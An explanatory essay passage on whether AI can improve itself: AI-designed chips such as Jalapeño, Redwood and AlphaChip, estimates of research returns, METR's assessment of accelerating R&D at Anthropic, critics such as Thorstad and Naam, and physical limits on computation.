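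That is valuable, but it can't account for most of Jalapeño's lead. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems used for comparison. OpenAI attributes the gains to designing the chip, memory, network and software together so that data moves around less, an approach that people chose. Shan and colleagues, who watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, think Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would be a fairer comparison. In the results they had, Jalapeño still does more work per watt than Rubin, but the two cost about the same per unit of work.

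### Checking a design before anyone makes it

Mistakes become expensive at the verification stage, and Architect Labs has handed that stage to AI more completely than OpenAI has. Its paper *Redwood* (2026) describes an AI chip, also called Redwood, for robots and other devices with limited power. From a specification by two architects, the company's system wrote the logic code, tests, mathematical proofs of correctness and low-level software in less than two weeks, with no human intervention below the level of the specification. When the architects wanted a change, the system had a rechecked version running on hardware within 48 hours.

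Every block of the design reached 95% "coverage", which roughly means that the tests exercised 95% of the items on the engineers' checklist. That doesn't mean the system found 95% of the errors, since some may lie in the remaining 5% and others in situations missing from the checklist.

No factory has made a Redwood chip. The design runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rewire after buying it, so a new version could be running in two days. Architect Labs measured Redwood on the FPGA and used the results to estimate how a version made by Samsung would perform (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*). By this estimate, it would do 1.75 times as much work as Nvidia's small robotics computer while using about 47% less power. Nvidia has announced a faster successor for the first half of 2027.

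A mistake on an FPGA sets Architect Labs back a couple of days, but the same mistake in a manufactured chip could mean going back to the factory and waiting months. Until a company has taken that risk, there is little evidence that its AI can be trusted to check a design on its own.

Others have used AI to take smaller designs closer to manufacture. Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes an AI agent from the start-up Verkor.io that turned a specification into a finished blueprint for a processor core in 12 hours. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one person who directed a group of AI agents on evenings and weekends, using ordinary consumer products, and reached tape-out, the point at which a design is sent for manufacture, in five weeks. The chip holds a small neural network, and its design went to a shared manufacturing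 run for small projects. The agents also produced formal proofs for the layers of the system. Expert teams had spent years on earlier systems verified this way.

AI agents can already take a small chip from specification to tape-out with very little human labour. A data-centre chip has far more parts that can interfere with one another, and a failed design costs far more, which is why Jalapeño had a full engineering team as well as AI.

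### AlphaChip and the argument over layout

Google has used AI for chip layout since 2020. A chip has dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and communication units, and each block contains many components connected by wires. Putting connected components far apart makes the wires longer, so signals take more time and energy, but packing everything together may leave no room for the wires.

AlphaChip treats chip layout as a game in which it places one component at a time on an empty grid. It receives a score for the quality of the finished layout and learns from these scores to place components better. It trains first on blocks from older chips. Mirhoseini and her colleagues at Google (2021) reported in *Nature* that it produced layouts in under six hours, while experts took months.

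Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, list the TPUs that used the system, and The Decoder gives the savings in wire length over human experts for the first and last of them:

| Chip | Tape-out | Blocks AlphaChip laid out | Reduction in wire length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 | 3.2% |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 | not given |
| Trillium | October 2022 | 25 | 6.2% |

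AlphaChip became more useful with each chip, but both intervals between tape-outs were 13 months. AlphaChip may still have saved time, because Google's schedule depends on much more than layout. But making one stage much faster doesn't necessarily bring the next chip sooner.

Researchers have bitterly disputed whether AlphaChip is better than other software. A group of chip-design researchers tried to reproduce the method and got much weaker results. Igor Markov, a chip-design specialist, alleged cherry-picking and misreporting in the *Nature* paper. Goldie and colleagues reply that the attempted reproduction left out the practice stage, used 26 machines instead of 512 to collect experience, stopped training too early, and used test chips with much larger and older types of transistor. They report that, on one processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without practice to approach what it could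 do in six hours with it.

*Nature* opened an investigation in 2023 and ended it in 2024 by publishing an addendum that upheld the work. Goldie and colleagues also point out that Markov worked for a company that licenses competing tools, though they had their own interest as the inventors of AlphaChip.

The critics have met some of these objections. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) added test chips with smaller transistors and a stronger conventional method for comparison in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they have since extended to cover the released version of AlphaChip. They maintain that nobody outside Google has confirmed how well the method scales or how its practice stage works. Goldie and colleagues say that AlphaChip beat two leading commercial programs in a blind comparison inside Google, by 13 blocks to 4 against one and 15 to 1 against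 the other, with the rest tied, but that licensing terms prevent them from publishing the details.

Google's use of the layouts in real TPUs is good evidence that they were at least adequate, since a bad layout would have damaged a project worth billions of dollars. The TPU team took a long time to trust the system, even after it was beating human experts on the usual measures. The dispute matters to the transhumanist argument because, if conventional software would have done just as well, AlphaChip saved some engineers' time but did little to improve AI hardware.

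### The two years after tape-out

OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. In its announcement with the chip company Broadcom, OpenAI (2026) called this probably the fastest development ever of an advanced chip of its kind. The clock started at the first logic code, ServeTheHome reports, after people had worked out the basic architecture. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring. The longer history looks like this:

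| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring and design work |
| Late 2024 | The team has an architectural concept |
| Early 2025 | Engineers begin the logic code |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| First half of 2026 | Sample chips run AI models in the laboratory |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI's target for first use in data centres |
| Late 2027 | Most of the planned production is due |

The Taiwanese company TSMC does the factory work. Making an advanced chip typically takes about three months and hundreds of steps. Chipmakers use machine learning to find defects and to correct the patterns that light prints on the wafer, while people run the factory, maintain its machines and decide how to handle unexpected problems. Packaging usually adds several weeks. Shan and colleagues say Jalapeño's memory probably comes from Samsung, so it also has to arrive in time. Broadcom adapts OpenAI's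 design for manufacturing and supplies the networking, and Celestica handles the boards and racks.

The chips then need electricity. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI is short of power for its data centres, more than money or floor space. Connecting a data centre to the grid often takes longer than building it, so some companies install gas turbines on the site. AI can help by designing chips that do more work per watt. With a fixed power supply, chips that are 1.5 times as efficient can run 1.5 times as much AI, provided factories can make enough of them.

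The period from the first logic code to late 2027 is about 33 months, nine of them before tape-out. If AI had done those nine months of work in an afternoon, the total would have fallen to 24 months, a reduction of little more than a quarter. This is the factory delay problem again, this time with a real chip. AI may shorten some of the remaining time by speeding up testing, software writing and production planning. OpenAI can also work on several generations at once, and by August 2026 it was well into designing a second. But it had only samples of the first chip by then, so the second generation's designers were presumably getting most of their help from AI running on other companies' hardware.

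The loop is also incomplete because Jalapeño isn't designed for training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). The chip can run the AI that helps OpenAI's researchers, which may well speed up their work. But OpenAI wouldn't expect to train that AI's successor on it, and the company says it will keep buying Nvidia's chips for training.

### Software, chip designs and factories

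Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation, separated three ways in which AI could speed up its own development in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published in 2025. In the software loop, AI writes better programs and finds better ways to train models. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better methods of making them. In the chip production loop, it helps build more factories, which make more chips. They argued that each loop could drive accelerating progress, and that before reaching physical limits the three together might increase effective computing power by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude. (Effective computing power counts better software as if it were extra hardware.)

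The loops have very different delays. Software can improve without new chips. A new chip design has to be manufactured, but an existing factory may be able to make it. Making more chips eventually requires new factories and the machines inside them.

Jalapeño shows how large the difference between the first two can be. Language models wrote much of the chip's low-level software, and for selected parts of one model their code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw the chip's output more than double under some conditions in less than two weeks, with no change to the hardware. A revised version of the hardware was expected to do about 25% more work per watt, but it was still in the factory in August 2026. New chips tend to have many easy software improvements left to find, so output is unlikely to keep doubling every two weeks. Even so, an AI could improve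 itself faster by starting with its software, as Yudkowsky had concluded by 2013.

The arithmetic circuits and layouts AI has worked on so far are also only a small part of the chip technology loop. Much of the progress in computing came from making transistors smaller, which requires new materials, new machines and many experimental wafers.

### How fast factories could multiply

Forethought's other 2025 essay, *The Industrial Explosion*, covers the slowest loop and expects three stages. First, AI directs human workers well enough to raise physical output perhaps tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and robot-run factories build more robots and factories, doubling about once a year. Much later, molecular machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

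*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a later study, tests the middle stage against American government statistics. These show what each of 398 industries buys from the others, how much equipment it uses and how quickly that equipment wears out. The study estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work and reinvested everything they made. For example, if machines worth $100 could make $80 worth of new machines a year while $10 worth wore out, the stock would grow by 70% a year.

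Robots turn out to be a minor expense. At $30 an hour, a robot working almost without a break does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so one that costs $30,000 pays for itself in six weeks. The growth rate depends much more on ordinary equipment and buildings. These are the results for factories that run around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance:

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Time to double |
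|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Poorer mines and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Part of the output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 26 months |

The growth is continuous, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate. If factories ran nonstop, doubling would take about nine months counting the delays, and a little over a year counting consumption too. The delay figures are based on the assumption that AI can speed up construction. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

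These figures are strong evidence against the view that physical production must always grow slowly. But they describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. To reach that mix, machinery would have to rise from about 1% of output to 17%, which would take several years by the study's estimate. Statistics on whole industries also can't show a shortage of one essential machine, such as the equipment that prints the finest circuits. And the calculation estimates how fast factories could multiply if robots had learned to do every physical job, but not when that will happen.

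Elon Musk told shareholders at Tesla's annual meeting in November 2025 that the company might have to build a "terafab", a very large chip factory, because he could see no other way to get enough chips, Reuters reported. He spoke of starting at 100,000 wafers a month. The plan is evidence that one of the industry's biggest customers expected existing factories to fall short, but it does not show that Tesla could make the chips, let alone that AI could build or run the factory. Advanced chips are very hard to make with few enough defects. Intel, with decades of experience, took years longer than planned to get its 10-nanometre process working properly.

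### What would complete the loop

AI can now improve the hardware AI runs on. It has made circuits smaller, laid out blocks of working TPUs and written complete designs for small chips. Language models can also improve a chip's performance after it leaves the factory. No AI has yet designed a leading data-centre chip without people setting the architecture, and none comes close to manufacturing one.

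"Its own" is the least accurate part of the claim. AlphaChip is a specialised program that lays out circuits, and better TPUs mostly benefit other systems. The models that helped with Jalapeño ran on Nvidia's chips. Redwood comes nearest to a closed loop. Architect Labs reports that Qwen, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, helped design the next Redwood while running on the current one. But a faster Redwood would only make Qwen run faster. To make Qwen more capable, Alibaba would still have to train a new version on other hardware.

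In a convincing demonstration of self-improvement, an AI would choose the architecture of a chip for training large models and take the design through to tape-out. Engineers could reject the design but not repair it. A factory would make the chip, and a human team using conventional tools and the same budget would design a rival for the same factory. If the AI's chip performed better, its developers would use it to train a new model, then ask the old and new models to design the next chip separately. One cycle of self-improvement would be complete only if the new model's design was better or took less time.

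People could still run the factory in that experiment, so it would test only the design half of the claim. To test the manufacturing half, researchers could track the hours of human work in each finished chip, from mining to installation. If robots took over that work and built their own replacements, the hours per chip would fall towards zero while production grew. Faster chip design could reduce engineers' small share of those hours but leave nearly all the rest unchanged.

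## Whether each round of improvement speeds up the next, and what would stop it

A round of self-improvement that goes through a chip factory takes two or three years. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore concentrate on software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). A company that finds a better way to train or run its models can use the improved model for its own research almost immediately, on the chips it already has.

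The group's 22 members include Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Some of them can see research that outsiders can't, though their employers gain if investors believe AI will soon improve itself.

AI already does much of the work of developing AI. Anthropic told outsiders that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures measure how much of the work AI does. They don't show whether improvements are coming faster and faster as a result, which an intelligence explosion would require.

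### What r measures

The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times performance doubles when the total work researchers have done on a problem doubles. If r is 1, doubling performance again takes as much work as they have already done, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.

With a fixed number of human researchers, progress would slow down at any of the values of r in dispute. Full automation changes this because better software also means more researchers, or faster ones. Suppose that doubling the software's performance doubles the effective workforce. The next doubling then takes

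2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table starts from an estimate, which Chan and colleagues use, that software improvements now double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months.

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
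| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 5.4 years | Never |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 4.5 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 7 weeks | About 3 years |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 0.72 times | 1 week | About 14 months |

Each doubling takes more work than the last in every row, including the two where progress accelerates. Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

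Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would speed up somewhat faster than under this formula. They use the economists' equation from the discussion of growth curves, where λ is the effect of extra effort and β is the rising difficulty of new ideas. They take average values from past research, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling then takes 2^−(1.40 − 1.01), or 0.76, times as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today.

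The formula behind the table sets λ at 1. With the same r of 1.39, it gives 0.82 instead of 0.76, and the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years. This slower figure may be more realistic. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, but Chan and colleagues themselves warn that extra researchers tend to duplicate each other's work.

### How well anyone knows r

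The range from 1.2 to 1.9 covers Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which they based on the history of three subfields of AI research. The 90% credible intervals, which should each contain the true value with 90% probability, run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third lies entirely above 1, so in the other two subfields the data would also fit a future in which progress fades after full automation.

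The measure of research effort is also rough. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field, which leaves out useful work in neighbouring fields, but a broader count would include people who contributed nothing.

A harder problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same period. Some inventions, including the transformer (the design behind modern language models), help a lot in large training runs but little in small ones. Some of the gains attributed to software may therefore have appeared only because companies bought more chips. If the number of chips stopped growing, r would be lower.

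*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A new design might make a training run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Comparing the two designs only at the larger size would show a fourfold improvement in software. Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion, but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months and their training runs don't grow much in that time. This is a guess about what the companies do, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

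Other omissions would make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which have recently been large. They also count a cleverer researcher as some number of ordinary ones, though there may be problems that no number of ordinary researchers could solve.

The evidence leans towards r being above 1, but not strongly enough to rely on. It also comes from a period when human researchers did nearly all the work. Economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, but growth in a software explosion would be many times faster.

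### Millions of researchers sharing the same chips

The automated workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and they assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

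But these researchers would all need to run experiments. If a company sets aside 100,000 GPUs for experiments and each experiment occupies 1,000 GPUs for a day, it can run 100 experiments a day, whether a thousand researchers design them or 20 million do. The extra researchers can help only by choosing better experiments or by learning the same things from smaller ones.

The outcome then depends on how small a useful experiment can be. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis which found that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for full-sized runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might learn to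 predict more. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which of these matters more.

Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. A large training run can last three months or more, no matter how many researchers are available. This delay is shorter than the factory delay, but Ord's proof about fixed generation times applies to it too.

Companies can partly avoid the wait for a new training run by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, and they can use better methods to finish a run sooner. But if a company doubles the efficiency of a three-month run, it has to choose between training an equally good model in six weeks and a better one in the full three months.

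Training data may also run short. According to the forecast that Chan and colleagues use, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. But in mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, since a computer can check the answers. AI research shares some of this advantage because an agent can change a training program and see whether it runs better. Feedback would be slower in biology, where an agent would have to wait for cells to grow or respond.

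### What METR found inside Anthropic

The estimates of r concern a future in which AI does all the research. The best evidence about the present comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

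METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change came from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces much of the method. METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, and staff surveys, and they interviewed about 15 people. They tracked progress with an index that combines many tests into a single score. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

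METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the researchers would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration.

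Other measures of AI's help are much larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. In informal polls, some employees thought the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. The gap between eight times the code and twice the progress suggests that something other than writing code limited the research most, or that much of the extra code matters less.

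The doubling could be misleading. The index relies on tasks that a computer can mark, and progress on messier work may have been slower. The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better. A rise in a test score depends partly on how the test makers space the scale, as Hutter's chess example showed. METR also said its figure might prove too low, because AI may soon take over more of the research.

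Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. That is a reasonable fear, but removing the evidence leaves readers relying on METR's judgement. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

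Some signs suggest that METR was not simply confirming what it expected. According to thezvi, its team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

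The pace of improvement can increase once without continuing to rise. Yudkowsky's man with the bond had a higher income after he bought it, but that income then stayed the same. METR compared two periods and found one change of speed. Anthropic kept adding chips throughout, so the result doesn't show what AI could do with a fixed supply. To detect a self-sustaining loop, METR would need to see several speed-ups, each following from the last, without growing outside help such as more chips.

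METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times during the assessment and it was not confident in the result. The blogger thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Anthropic says that AI cannot yet develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point is not inevitable.

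### Better models without larger training runs

If better software can sustain the loop of self-improvement, models should be able to improve a great deal without much larger training runs. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published some evidence that they do, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was replying to Pachocki's proposal that companies pace AI development partly by limiting "pretraining loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Pretraining loss leaves out the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

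IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article, gives Kaplan's comparisons between loss and a combined test score of the type METR used:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's first three models in the table were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored lower than o1. Three versions of Claude Sonnet similarly scored 130, 133 and 140 with hardly any change in loss.

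Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some with far fewer. Outsiders had generally assumed more. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish says many recent gains came from better algorithms, not only from more computing power. He expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

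This supports the choice to look at software first, but it doesn't show that software can advance with a fixed number of chips. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power too. The figure of 10²⁶ covers the training of a finished model, not the experiments Anthropic ran to learn how to train it with so little computing power. A company might use far more chips to find an efficient method than to apply it.

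### Eighteen times the effort for the same progress

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) accepts for the sake of argument that machines could become about as intelligent as people. He disputes the growth that is supposed to follow, mainly because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the first fish are easy to catch and the rest are deeper and warier.

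Advances in both medicine and computing have come to require more research. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (after inflation) produced more than forty new drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. Moore's law continued between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry kept increasing its research, and by the end the same rate of improvement took 18 times as much research as at the start. Thorstad argues that replacing the researchers with machines would not help, because the remaining discoveries would be just as hard for machines to make.

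At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling therefore took roughly 14% more effort than the last, which makes r about 5. If every doubling had also doubled the effective number of researchers, the next would have taken only 57% as long. The returns on this research were therefore easily high enough for an explosion.

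That calculation makes the software loop look stronger than it is, because the figures for Moore's law count spending on equipment as well as people, while a software loop with a fixed number of chips adds only the equivalent of people. Chan and colleagues say that r is lower when only labour is counted. Still, the history of Moore's law doesn't show that diminishing returns prevent acceleration. Half of the loop was missing, since doubling the number of transistors did not double the number of chip designers.

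### Chess ratings, task lengths and research

Thorstad has a better objection. He doubts that intelligence rises in proportion to the quantities engineers improve. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, and found that in each field computing power grew exponentially while performance rose at most linearly.

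For chess, at least, the straight line comes partly from the rating scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points in their games, and a player rated 800 above should score about a hundred times as many. If a player's rating rises by the same amount each year, this ratio against a fixed opponent multiplies by the same factor each year, so the same progress could be called linear or exponential.

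Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had. METR has since supplied a candidate, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Chan and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The tasks are mostly in software, and the money and computing power behind the models also grew exponentially. But exponential growth in task length is a much better result than linear gains from the same inputs.

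Neither scale measures how much research a better model can do, which is the quantity the loop depends on. The calculations with r assumed that doubling the software's performance doubles the effective workforce. If it instead adds only 41%, performance must double twice to double the workforce once. With r at 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, each doubling of performance then takes 1.44 times as much work as the last, with 1.41 times as many workers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes about 2% longer than the one before, so even the fastest row of the table no longer shows any acceleration.

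When an improvement lets a company run twice as many copies of a model on the same chips, the number of workers doubles. When an improvement makes the model cleverer, nobody knows how many extra workers that equals, and this is probably the most important unknown in the dispute. Chan and colleagues call their own assumption about it "potentially questionable". They also remark that one genius may outdo any number of mediocre researchers, which suggests that the true number could be higher than they assume as well as lower.

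### One slow step, and one past success

Thorstad also argues, again following Amdahl's law, that a single bottleneck can hold up everything else. The best reply is that the slow part can shrink. If automation spreads from 90% of the work to 99%, the maximum speed-up rises from ten times to a hundred. Chan and colleagues cite a mathematical model in which automation can produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks if it spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

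His argument is stronger when he says that one success is weak evidence about a long process. He makes this point against Chalmers, who used Turing's achievements to argue that a little more intelligence makes a large difference in designing machines. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. The same criticism applies to current estimates of r, which describe only the past few years. Even if r is 1.5 today, it could fall below 1 after five more doublings, and progress would then slow again. Chan and colleagues agree that r must fall below 1 eventually.

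Five doublings would make software 32 times as good, and twenty would make it about a million times as good. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is therefore fair when someone forecasts that machines will surpass people as far as people surpass mice. It is a weaker objection to a forecast of a few years of very fast progress.

### Naam's estimate of a much weaker loop

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects AI to keep improving very rapidly by the standards of other technologies. But he calculates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that companies need exponentially more resources just to maintain their pace, and that better AI may be one of those resources.

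On the simplest reading of his figure, each improvement in AI leads directly to another only a fifth or a tenth as large. At a fifth, the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25, so the loop would add 25% to whatever people achieved by other means and then fade. At a tenth, it would add about 11%.

In an essay published in September 2026, Naam wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR reported in its assessment that the pace had doubled, based on data from unreleased models that he could not have seen. This is the strongest reply to Naam and counts heavily against this part of his argument, but it does not refute his main claim, because a company whose resources are also growing can speed up without a self-sustaining loop.

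Chan and colleagues agree with Naam that productivity gains from AI have not reached the level needed for an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it, while Naam thinks there is far to go. Both sides want the companies to publish more. The most useful figures would be how much a company spends on human researchers, chips for experiments and chips for running automated researchers, and what it gets from each.

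### The least energy a computation can use

Every version of the loop has to stop somewhere, because computers are physical objects. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that engineers can push only so much power through a chip before it overheats. A different kind of chip might avoid these limits, but Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, applies whatever the computer is made of.

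Today's chips are far from this limit. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws up to 700 watts, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But each operation involves many small steps that each erase something. If it erases a thousand bits, which is only a rough guess, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum. In that case, engineers could double its efficiency about 18 times before reaching the limit, which would take 36 years at one doubling every two years.

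On the same rough guess, a machine at the limit could perform about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on the 20 watts that a brain uses. This is about 700,000 times Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, or 70,000 times if that estimate is ten times too low.

Landauer's limit falls with temperature, so a computer in deep space, at about three degrees above absolute zero, could in principle erase a bit using about a hundredth of the energy needed at room temperature. Bernal's beings in the cold between the planets would have had this advantage, but they would also have needed a way to get rid of their heat. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which never discards its intermediate results, could in theory use even less energy. Nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

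Once efficiency stops improving, more computation needs more power. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, roughly 290,000 times as much as a cluster of 100,000 H100s. If a single system used all of it, that would allow 18 more doublings. With the 18 from better efficiency, that makes 36 doublings, or about 70 billion times the computing power of the present cluster. At one doubling every six months, the pace in the earlier factory illustration, the system would reach this ceiling in 18 years. After that, it would have to find more energy or change the way it computes.

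### Far above human level, but not without limit

Physical limits rule out endless growth, at least for an ordinary computer with a fixed supply of energy. They still allow machines far more capable than people, and Chalmers's version of the forecast doesn't require infinite growth.

Going far beyond the human level doesn't require an intelligence explosion either. Thorstad, who rejects the explosion, calculates that a quantity that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in 20 years. Genewein and colleagues describe a faster trend that needs no further acceleration. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing for the same money, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms make each operation about three times as effective. Together, these increase effective computing power roughly tenfold every year.

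Nobody can keep multiplying spending by 2.5 every year for long. Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider the effect of better chips and algorithms alone, and estimate that the cost of a given piece of AI work would fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost a little under a thousand dollars in ten years. This would be an enormous change even if the best models never became smarter.

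It is less certain that ability would grow as fast as computing power. If computing power grows tenfold every year and each step up in ability needs ten times as much of it as the last, ability rises by one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to computing power, it also grows tenfold every year. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, along with anything in between. They expect even accelerating growth to level off eventually in an S-shaped curve, as it does in other finite systems, but they don't know when.

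Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice. He is undecided about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. He may be right about 2040, but the speed of improvement still matters a great deal to anyone who has to prepare for it. A thousandfold improvement over 20 years leaves time to pass laws, build factories and change course several times, while the same improvement in two years leaves almost none.

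More computing power and intelligence would not make every physical task possible. Genewein and colleagues say that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could cure ageing, upload a human brain or rearrange matter at will. These are three of the things transhumanists most hope for.
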